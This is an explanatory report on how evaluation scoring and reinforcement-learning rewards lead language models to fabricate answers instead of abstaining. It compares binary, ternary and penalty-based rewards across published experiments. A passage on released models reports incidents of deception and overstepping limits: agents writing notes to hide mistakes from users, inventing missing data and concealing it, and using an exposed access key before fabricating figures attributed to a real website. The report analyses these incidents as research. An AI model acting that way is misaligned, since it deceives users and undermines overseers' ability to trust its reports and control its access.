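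The two unstated columns also show how many errors the check prevented. Both score the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of all questions that the model got wrong. With the check, this share fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. However, between about a fifth and a third of the answers the check withdrew were correct, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, lost 10 percentage points of correct answers along with 19 points of wrong ones.

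### What does stating the penalty add?

An unstated penalty of 1 also favoured the check, for all four models. In fact a much smaller one would have been enough. For Gemini 3 Pro, where the check was most costly relative to the errors it prevented, the break-even penalty is 10/19, or a little over half a point. For the other three it is lower. (The notes of Kalai's lecture say that with a closed rubric the check loses on "net score", which they define as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. The published results have it winning on that measure and losing only on accuracy.)

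At a penalty of 1, the check raised scores at least as much when the question didn't state the penalty as when it did. GPT-5's score rose by 0.23 with the penalty unstated and by 0.12 with it stated, and Grok 4's rose by 0.19 and 0.04. This is probably because the models already abstained more when told about the scoring, which left fewer errors for the check to catch. Most of the change in incentives therefore came from the penalty itself, and a developer would have had sufficient reason to adopt the check even if SimpleQA had penalised errors without saying so.

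The contrast between stated and unstated scoring is clearest at a penalty of 0, where the consistency check lowers ordinary accuracy but raises accuracy under the open rubric. However, Kalai and colleagues used slightly different techniques in the two cases. A model told to guess gains nothing from abstaining, so under the open rubric they replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column therefore come from choosing between answers. This might have raised ordinary accuracy too, but they didn't test it.

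One reasonable defence of this design is that a system that reads the scoring rules can switch between the two procedures, which it can't do when the rules are unstated. A developer could then build one system that abstains when errors are heavily penalised and still does well on accuracy. But the table might suggest a broader claim than this defence supports. Open rubrics remove the conflict between caution and accuracy only for systems that adapt to the instructions, and developers still have to build that ability.

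Stating the rubric also makes it easier to separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 on ordinary accuracy but 0.46 when told to guess, while the other three models' scores hardly changed. It had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and some of its answers to these were right when it guessed. It was 12 points behind GPT-5 on ordinary accuracy, but only 4 points behind when both models were told there was no penalty for wrong answers.

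GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show the same effect more strongly. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the ordinary questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and question | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
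| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

(These figures come from a new run and differ somewhat from the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025, in which GPT-5-mini appears as gpt-5-thinking-mini.)

o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary questions, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points more accurate. Both differences in accuracy are statistically significant. Apparently, GPT-5-mini has slightly more knowledge but scored lower on the ordinary questions because it guessed less often.

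GPT-5-mini's caution was also fairly well judged. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test's questions but got fewer than one in ten of them right, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Without the instruction, it was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with about 21% for o4-mini.

SimpleQA's existing F-score would also have put GPT-5-mini ahead on the ordinary questions, by about 0.23 to 0.21. As with the consistency check, scoring the same answers differently would have been enough to reverse the order. The open rubric instead reversed the order by changing the answers. At a penalty of 0, it doesn't reward GPT-5-mini's usual caution but does stop that caution from lowering the model's score.

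### From a stated threshold to ordinary use

Telling the models about the scoring did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below 0 without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A negative average score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Models that followed the instructions perfectly and judged their own confidence accurately would have stayed above both figures. This broadly agrees with Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that models responded poorly to stated penalties.

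Kalai and colleagues present their results as evidence about incentives, and the results can't be evidence of much else, because nobody retrained a model and no developer made a decision based on the scores. The experiment shows that one way of scoring would favour the consistency check and another would discourage it. Whether fabrication would become rarer if leaderboards changed their scoring depends on how developers responded. They might still reject the consistency check because it requires two answers and a judgement for every question. They might also find an easier way to raise an open-rubric score, such as training a model to recognise the rubric text and abstain more when it appears.

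That possibility matters because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday doesn't add that a wrong answer is three times as bad as a right one is good. A model could follow every stated threshold and still fabricate answers freely when the user states none.

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini illustrate the risk. When told to guess, the two models performed almost identically, and both answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. They differed only on the ordinary questions, where GPT-5-mini abstains on most of what it doesn't know, and a typical user would notice that difference. A leaderboard that replaced ordinary accuracy with accuracy under an open rubric would test knowledge more fairly, but it would hide this difference. Open-rubric tests with higher penalties might show it, but Kalai and colleagues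 don't report any for these two models.

They suggest that tests with unstated scoring could also be useful, if the scores reflected how serious an error would be in each context. Such a test would measure whether a model can work out for itself that a question about an elevator's capacity calls for more care than one about an acronym. But somebody would have to decide how bad each error is, which the stated penalty was meant to avoid.

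Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is also a simplification. A model can say "probably some time in autumn", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means, any of which may be more useful than a plain "I don't know". A long answer, such as a biography, can contain one false date among fifty true statements. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they say it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. SimpleQA avoids these problems because its questions have short answers, so the experiment gives little indication of how an open rubric would work for longer answers.

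For ordinary conversations, a developer could put a threshold in the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that current models would follow it only loosely. A developer who wanted more caution would have to change the model's default behaviour, which comes largely from its training.

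## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to guess?

For questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from a program called a verifier, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The pressure to guess comes from how the training algorithm uses these rewards to change the model's weights, not from any instruction to guess.

Much of the recent research uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO has no such network and instead compares several responses to the same question.

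### One question, four responses

GRPO first samples a group of responses to one question, and the verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes in this form:

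advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The words of that response become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

Suppose the question is about somebody's birthday, and the model gives the right date once, gives a wrong date twice and says "I don't know" once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

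| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong date | 0 | −0.58 |
| Another wrong date | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 |

The update suppresses the abstention just as strongly as it does each error. Giving failures a negative reward makes no difference if abstentions receive it too. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its binary reward as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, which gives the same four advantages.

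Training can remove abstentions and leave errors, even though both get the same push, because the advantages in a group always add up to 0. Here the three dates have a combined advantage of +0.58 and the abstention has −0.58, so training favors giving a date overall, even though two of the dates were wrong. The same is true of any group that contains both an abstention and a correct answer. Since a model uses the same weights for every question, it can learn a general habit of giving a date, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. This last step is an inference from the arithmetic, but the results of the experiments below match it.

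If the model gives a third wrong date instead of the correct one, all four rewards are 0, and so are their mean and standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage comes out as 0. These rewards therefore don't train the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, make the same point about groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Yet these are often the questions on which abstaining would have been best. Under a binary reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage, since its advantage is negative when the group includes a correct answer and 0 when it doesn't.

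Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a lucky guess a larger advantage when few responses are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. If s is the share of correct responses in the group, each correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each of the others gets −√(s/(1 − s)). A single correct answer among 16 therefore gets +3.87, more than twice as much as in the group of four, and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each.

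The verifier can't distinguish a date the model remembered from one it guessed correctly. When a guess is correct, the update teaches the model a true fact about one person, but it also strengthens whatever led the model to guess, which will usually produce false dates for other people.

### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured whether models lose the ability to decline to answer. They trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Two were Qwen base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were instruction-tuned assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used PPO,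 so their results don't depend on the details of GRPO.

The test questions were unanswerable. In one original problem, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, somebody erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The model has to find the erased number, which is 7. Shi and Zhao's team removed the words "starting with 1", so the set could run either from 1 to 69 with 7 erased or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. The trained model assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

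Refusals became rarer after training for all four models on all three test sets. The paper's abstract reports reductions of more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, no model refused more than 2% of the altered competition problems, or more than 16% of the questions in SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

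Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows the refusal rates on two test sets after each kind of training.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
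| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The rewards were still 1 and 0, with no extra penalty for errors, but "I don't know" was now sometimes the right answer. This is the exception to the theorem of Kalai and colleagues that binary scoring always favours an answer over an abstention. The comparison is well controlled, since the two runs differed only in a tenth of the training problems. It shows that the near absence of refusals came from the training questions and their rewards, and was not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

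The evidence is weaker for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. Nobody can answer a problem with missing information, whereas a question about someone's birthday usually has an answer, even if a particular model hasn't learned it. The study's five answerable benchmarks all tested quantitative problems, mainly in mathematics. On these, the 10% mix usually lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. The study didn't test answerable factual questions, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many that it could answer.

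The training data was also imperfect. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample of 300 to be properly unanswerable. All 246 altered problems in the test set had passed a human check.

### From mathematics to facts

Two 2026 studies are close to a replication on factual questions, with GRPO instead of PPO. Both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the prompted model with the same model after training with a binary reward. Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions, a large set of factual questions. Wei and colleagues averaged results over four benchmarks, first with the model relying on its memory and then with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows percentages of all questions before and after training. In the last four rows, the abstention share is what remains after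 subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Study, model and test | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Llama, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 56.3 | 55.3 → 43.7 | 6.0 → 0.0 |
| Gao, Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 63.0 | 32.5 → 0.0 |
| Wei, Llama, from memory | 32.1 → 36.7 | 53.1 → 63.3 | 14.8 → 0.0 |
| Wei, Qwen, from memory | 22.7 → 28.6 | 61.4 → 70.6 | 15.9 → 0.8 |
| Wei, Llama, with documents | 37.7 → 52.2 | 54.1 → 47.7 | 8.2 → 0.1 |
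| Wei, Qwen, with documents | 38.6 → 47.9 | 46.5 → 50.1 | 14.9 → 2.0 |

Abstention almost vanished every time, and the habit of guessing carried over to questions unlike the training data. Gao and colleagues tested their two models on general trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions, and both models abstained on 0.0% of each set. Before training, Qwen had abstained on 17.0% of the trivia questions and 21.8% of the biomedical ones.

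The share of wrong answers rose in only four of the six rows and fell in the other two, while accuracy rose in all six. The change in the share of wrong answers equals the abstentions lost minus the correct answers gained. In the Gao experiment, Llama's abstention rate had only 6 points to fall and its accuracy rose by 17.6 points, so its share of wrong answers fell by 11.6 points. Qwen's abstention rate fell by 32.5 points and its accuracy rose by 14 points, so its share of wrong answers rose by 18.5 points.

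Among the questions the models failed to answer correctly, however, the hallucination rate on NaturalQuestions rose from about 90% to 100% for Llama and from about 58% to 100% for Qwen. Both models produce more correct answers after training, but they now make something up whenever they don't have one. A developer could easily miss this effect, because accuracy improved and Llama even made fewer errors overall.

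Models learn to guess from binary rewards, but also from supervised fine-tuning on questions that are always paired with a correct answer. In both studies, this fine-tuning eliminated abstention too. On NaturalQuestions, it left Llama with 60.0% wrong answers and Qwen with 69.9%, both higher than after reinforcement learning.

The best evidence that the reward matters comes from another comparison by Wei and colleagues, who trained Llama with GRPO under two reward schemes. With the binary reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. With a reward of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors, the model kept abstaining at a substantial rate. The model and algorithm were the same, so the binary reward must have caused at least most of the drop.

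### Was the overconfidence already there?

A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning only exposes overconfidence that the models already had, and some of the same figures support it. The four models that Shi and colleagues tested refused on average between 0% and 20% of the unanswerable questions when training began. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training, compared with 92% afterwards, so most of its unjustified answers came from a tendency that was already present. In the Gao experiment, Llama was wrong on more than half of NaturalQuestions and abstained on only 6% before any training with a binary reward.

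A "before" measurement on an instruction-tuned model doesn't show what pretraining alone produced, because the model has already been through post-training, which may have included rewards that favoured confident answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. A well-calibrated pretrained model may still state one answer as fact instead of abstaining, but the probabilities it gives to different answers carry useful information about its uncertainty.

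To examine how much of that information appears in the responses, Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and took the most common one. For the untrained Llama, larger samples led to more correct answers, more abstentions and fewer hallucinations on CRAG, one of their four benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for accuracy, the most common response was almost never an abstention, so training had removed a signal that a developer could have used. With large samples, the trained models hallucinated more than the untrained one did.

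This doesn't settle whether the model also lost its internal signal of which questions it can answer. A vote can return "I don't know" only if some of the responses are "I don't know", and the trained models had stopped giving that answer. In the hallucination-tax study, when at least a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, the two instruction-tuned models often reached high refusal rates within the first 50 training steps. They could probably already detect missing information to some extent and learned to act on it, since it seems unlikely that they learned to detect it from scratch in that time.

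The rival explanation is therefore mostly right about how overconfident models were before this training, but wrong about the training's effect. Binary rewards removed most of the remaining abstentions from models that already answered too often. This matters a lot for a model like Qwen, which abstained on about a third of the questions beforehand, but little for a model that hardly ever abstained, so replacing a binary reward with a neutral one wouldn't be enough to make the second kind of model cautious.

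All these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most used one kind of question at a time. Frontier developers mix many tasks and rewards, some of which may favour honest refusals, so the experiments only show the effect of a binary reward when little else counteracts it.

### When people supply the reward

When a program can't check a response, such as advice or a summary, developers often score it with a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of responses. In the usual formula, if response A scores d points higher than response B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−d).

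Suppose annotators see a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and choose the confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. GRPO can enlarge this small preference. In a group of two confident and two hedged responses that are otherwise equally good, the confident ones get an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1, however small the gap is. In practice, the responses would also differ in other ways, which would dilute the effect.

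If every response a model gives to a question is either wrong or an abstention, a binary verifier gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing. A reward model still ranks them, and if it scores confident prose higher, it will rank a confident falsehood above "I don't know".

There is some evidence that annotators and reward models have this preference. Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined preference data used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tended to favour responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. Annotators can have this preference without wanting to be misled, since someone who can't check an answer may reasonably find a clear one more useful, and a hedge makes a correct answer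 worse.

The effect on abstention is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues included a baseline called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). When the models answered from memory, this baseline barely changed Qwen's abstention rate, from 15.9% to 15.7%, and raised Llama's from 14.8% to 21.5%. Neither rate collapsed as it did under a binary reward. Llama still hallucinated more than before, because its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%.

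How preference training affects abstention probably depends on which responses the data favour. Gao and colleagues tested a method that trains on preferences among correct answers, abstentions and errors. It raised abstention on NaturalQuestions from 6.0% to 30.7% for Llama and from 32.5% to 43.2% for Qwen. But on the trivia questions, Qwen's abstention fell from 17.0% to 1.7%, so even preferences designed to encourage abstention didn't do so reliably. There is therefore better evidence that preference data are biased towards confidence than that this bias makes models stop saying "I don't know".

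### Evidence from released models

OpenAI's reasoning models brought public attention to the possibility that more reinforcement learning causes more hallucination. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gave results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. Their accuracy was 59%, 36% and 47% respectively. If all these figures are shares of the full set of questions, o3 left 8% unanswered, o4-mini 16% and o1 37%.

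That pattern and o3's higher accuracy are both consistent with a growing habit of guessing. Shi and colleagues cite the system card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but all three models in the comparison, including o1, are reasoning models, so it can't show that. The models also differed in size and training data, and a smaller model such as o4-mini probably knows fewer facts. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference came from the reward.

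Later models don't support a simple link either. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are small reasoning models from OpenAI, but gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA because it abstained much more often. Whatever OpenAI changed, training the newer model to reason evidently didn't prevent it from learning to abstain.

More recent cases involve models that work for long periods with tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, two of which involved invented data. One arose during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model writes summaries of its work to help it continue long tasks, and some of these contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, one agent that failed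 to find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

Accounts differ on whether the model actually invented data. Mediafax describes a proposal to do so, and Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports notes that directed the system to invent missing data. But 李, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, says the model did make up "plausible historical values" and hid this until somebody asked directly.

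There is no such doubt about the other case. An internal model was looking for earnings figures for a county in California. It used an access key that somebody had left exposed online, but found only metadata. The model then made up the figures and attributed them to the website the user had asked for. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 May 2026, ten days after the date Mediafax gives for it.

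A model that gives a wrong birthday may have only a vague internal sign that it is guessing. The agents in these reports, by contrast, had searched for the data and failed to find it, so better calibration wouldn't have helped much. A reward could still encourage them to invent figures. If a grader sees only the final answer and sometimes accepts invented figures, inventing them will sometimes earn a point and reporting the failure never will, as with the four birthdays. Hiding the invention would also increase the expected reward, because an admission would make the grader less likely to accept the answer.

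It is not known whether that happened here. 李 connects the incidents with reinforcement learning, in which a model can find shortcuts to a high reward, and reports that OpenAI is strengthening the penalties for such behaviour. But 李 doesn't report that OpenAI traced the invented values to any particular reward. According to Mediafax, OpenAI warned that the incidents were individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

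OpenAI gave only one rate, which covers instructions to conceal mistakes or other misaligned behaviour, whether or not the model invented any data. Its monitoring found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra, a later model. This eightfold reduction is encouraging, but like the difference between o1 and o3, it could have many causes. To find out whether the reward was responsible, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice on tasks with missing data, giving credit in only one of the runs for reporting that the data couldn't be found.

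## Does changing the reward reduce fabrication?

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, on the same questions and with the same algorithm, changing only the reward. Several research groups have done this, or something close to it, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. When wrong answers scored lower than abstentions, the models usually gave far fewer wrong answers. They also gave fewer correct answers, and how many fewer varied a lot between tasks.

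### Rescoring the four birthdays

The simplest change is a ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In the earlier group of four responses, the model names the right date once, names a wrong date twice and says "I don't know" once. The group's mean reward is now −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so GRPO calculates different advantages for the same responses.

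| Response | Binary advantage | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong date | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Another wrong date | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

The abstention has risen from −0.58 to +0.30, and the total for the three dates has fallen from +0.58 to −0.30. The update still favours the correct date most, but it no longer favours naming a date over abstaining.

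The change is larger when the model doesn't know the answer at all. If it gives three wrong dates and abstains once, a binary reward produces no update. The ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer in four gets under the binary reward.

Whether an abstention gains or loses depends on how often the model's other responses are right. Suppose a group of n responses contains c correct answers and w errors, and each error costs L points. The mean reward is (c − Lw)/n. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the mean is negative, that is, when c < Lw. This is the same as

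c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L).

The left-hand side is the share of the sampled answers that are right, and the right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. The algorithm therefore applies the threshold rule to each question and uses its own samples as a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right. With L = 1, it reinforces abstention if errors outnumber correct answers and discourages it if correct answers outnumber errors. (Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention. That is true of the binary reward, but the four birthdays are a counterexample for the ternary one.)

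### TruthRL

The cleanest test comes from TruthRL, the method Wei and colleagues built on this reward. They trained the same Llama and Qwen models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on the same CRAG questions as in their binary-reward runs, but with the ternary reward. The table compares the two sets of results, averaged over CRAG and the three other benchmarks. All figures are percentages of all questions, and the last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two.

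| Model and test | Correct, binary → ternary | Wrong, binary → ternary | No answer, binary → ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 28.6 → 18.6 | 70.6 → 12.9 | 0.8 → 68.5 |
| Llama, from memory | 36.7 → 31.0 | 63.3 → 20.5 | 0.0 → 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9 → 37.6 | 50.1 → 14.6 | 2.0 → 47.8 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2 → 44.4 | 47.7 → 18.8 | 0.1 → 36.8 |

The ternary reward cut the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 6 to 10. Models gave three to eight fewer wrong answers for every correct answer they lost. The remaining answers were also more often correct. When Qwen answered from memory, for example, about 59% of its answers were right after ternary training, compared with 29% after binary training. The two versions differ only in their reward, so the reward must have caused the difference.

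The paper's abstract reports more favorable figures. Hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and "truthfulness", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. But the comparison is between the trained Llama and the untrained one, on the benchmark used for training. Some of the gain comes from practice at the task, which training with the binary reward also provides. Llama trained with the binary reward got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong on the same questions.

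The effect carried over to factual benchmarks that the models hadn't trained on. With documents available, Llama's share of wrong answers on NaturalQuestions was 24.9% after ternary training and 40.5% after binary training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the shares were 14.9% and 37.0%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need more steps, they were 15.9% and 73.7%, but accuracy was also much lower after ternary training, at 15.0% compared with 26.1%. The ternary-trained Llama's truthfulness score on MuSiQue was −0.9, slightly lower than a program that always abstained would have scored.

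Transfer to mathematics is harder to judge. On GSM8K, Llama was wrong on 16.3% of the problems before training and 12.7% after ternary training, while its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues don't report a result for the binary reward on this test, so it isn't clear how much of the small improvement came from the penalty for errors.

They also trained larger models, again comparing them only with the untrained versions. On CRAG, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2%. Across the four benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3's share fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 51%. These reductions are smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama's, partly because the larger models made fewer errors to begin with.

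Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce fabrication. For a baseline called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Answering from memory after this training, Qwen was wrong on 11.3% of the questions, slightly fewer than after ternary training, but it was right on only 9.8%, about half as many as after ternary training.

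Wei and colleagues also used these labels to test whether a model needs a penalty for errors, or only some questions on which abstaining is the right answer. An abstention earned +1 on any question that the model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. Adding this rule to the binary reward lowered Llama's share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, averaged over the four benchmarks with documents. The ternary reward alone lowered it to 18.8%, and adding the labels made no further difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels become outdated because they describe what the model knew before training began.

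### What should an abstention earn?

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If correct answers earn 1, errors earn −1 and abstentions earn r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 25% when r is −0.5, 50% when r is 0, and 75% when r is 0.5. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
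|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model responded to the thresholds as expected. The first increase in the threshold lowered accuracy by about one point and the error rate by 7.5 points. The second lowered accuracy by six points and the error rate by less than four.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because the model trained with it had the highest truthfulness score. But that score also gives abstentions 0, so it favours a model trained with the same values. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would lead by about 52 to 49. Experimenters must decide how bad an error is compared with an abstention before they can identify the best reward, and they express that decision in how the evaluation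 scores each one.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and raised the penalty for errors instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty. Their most controlled experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 puzzles in which the model has to work out which inhabitants of an island are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

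With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it answered 77.5% correctly and abstained on 19.5%, so it got at most 3% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, although the puzzles weren't labelled by difficulty. Of the answers it gave, 95% were right, compared with 84% for the model with no penalty. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of its answers were right.

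This comparison nearly isolates the effect of changing the reward, but the run with no penalty used slightly different training settings, and the penalty for badly formatted answers grew along with the penalty for errors.

The puzzles suit the method because a model can often detect when its reasoning has reached a contradiction. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two less artificial tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They also tested the medical models on a dataset not used in training, MedQA, whose questions are much longer and concern individual patients. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

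| Penalty (L) | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 47.5 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 | 42.8 / 32.8 / 24.4 |
| 2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 | 18.9 / 7.1 / 74.0 |
| 5 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 | 4.8 / 0.8 / 94.4 |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On MedMCQA, the same penalty lowered the error rate by 28 points but also lowered accuracy by 18 points, and with a penalty of 5 the model answered only about one question in fourteen.

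Part of the difference follows from the threshold rule. A model that is right on half of its answers has many more questions below any given threshold than one that is right on 88%. But the medical model was also worse at choosing when to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by taking the questions on which the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained, and checking how often the model trained with no penalty got them right. On MATH, the no-penalty model got 33.6% of those questions right, compared with 88.5% overall. On MedMCQA, it got 37.6% right, compared with 50.1% overall. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, which limits how large the MedMCQA gap could be, but the medical model's abstentions still look much less selective.

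This matters because hallucinations usually involve facts rather than puzzles. A model working through a proof can detect that it is stuck, but when it picks a drug from a list, it may have little to rely on beyond vague familiarity. However, the factual models that Wei and colleagues trained lost fewer correct answers for each error avoided than the medical model did. They were four to five times larger, which probably helped, and they answered in free text, where a blind guess is hardly ever right.

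An abstention in these experiments sometimes reflects a decision to stop working. In a sample of 44 abstentions on the puzzles, 59% cited effort, as in "This is taking too long", and only 23% said that the puzzle was too hard. The prompt included an instruction that encouraged this, which was to abstain if the model couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

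Developers can recover some of the lost answers by using several models in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem first to the model trained with a penalty of 10. If it abstained, they tried the models with penalties of 5, 2 and 1 in turn. The sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.53 models per problem. It matched the accuracy of the model trained with no penalty and made about 40% fewer errors. Adding the no-penalty model at the end raised accuracy to 90.0% but also raised the error rate to 10.0%.

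### Would a prompt have been enough?

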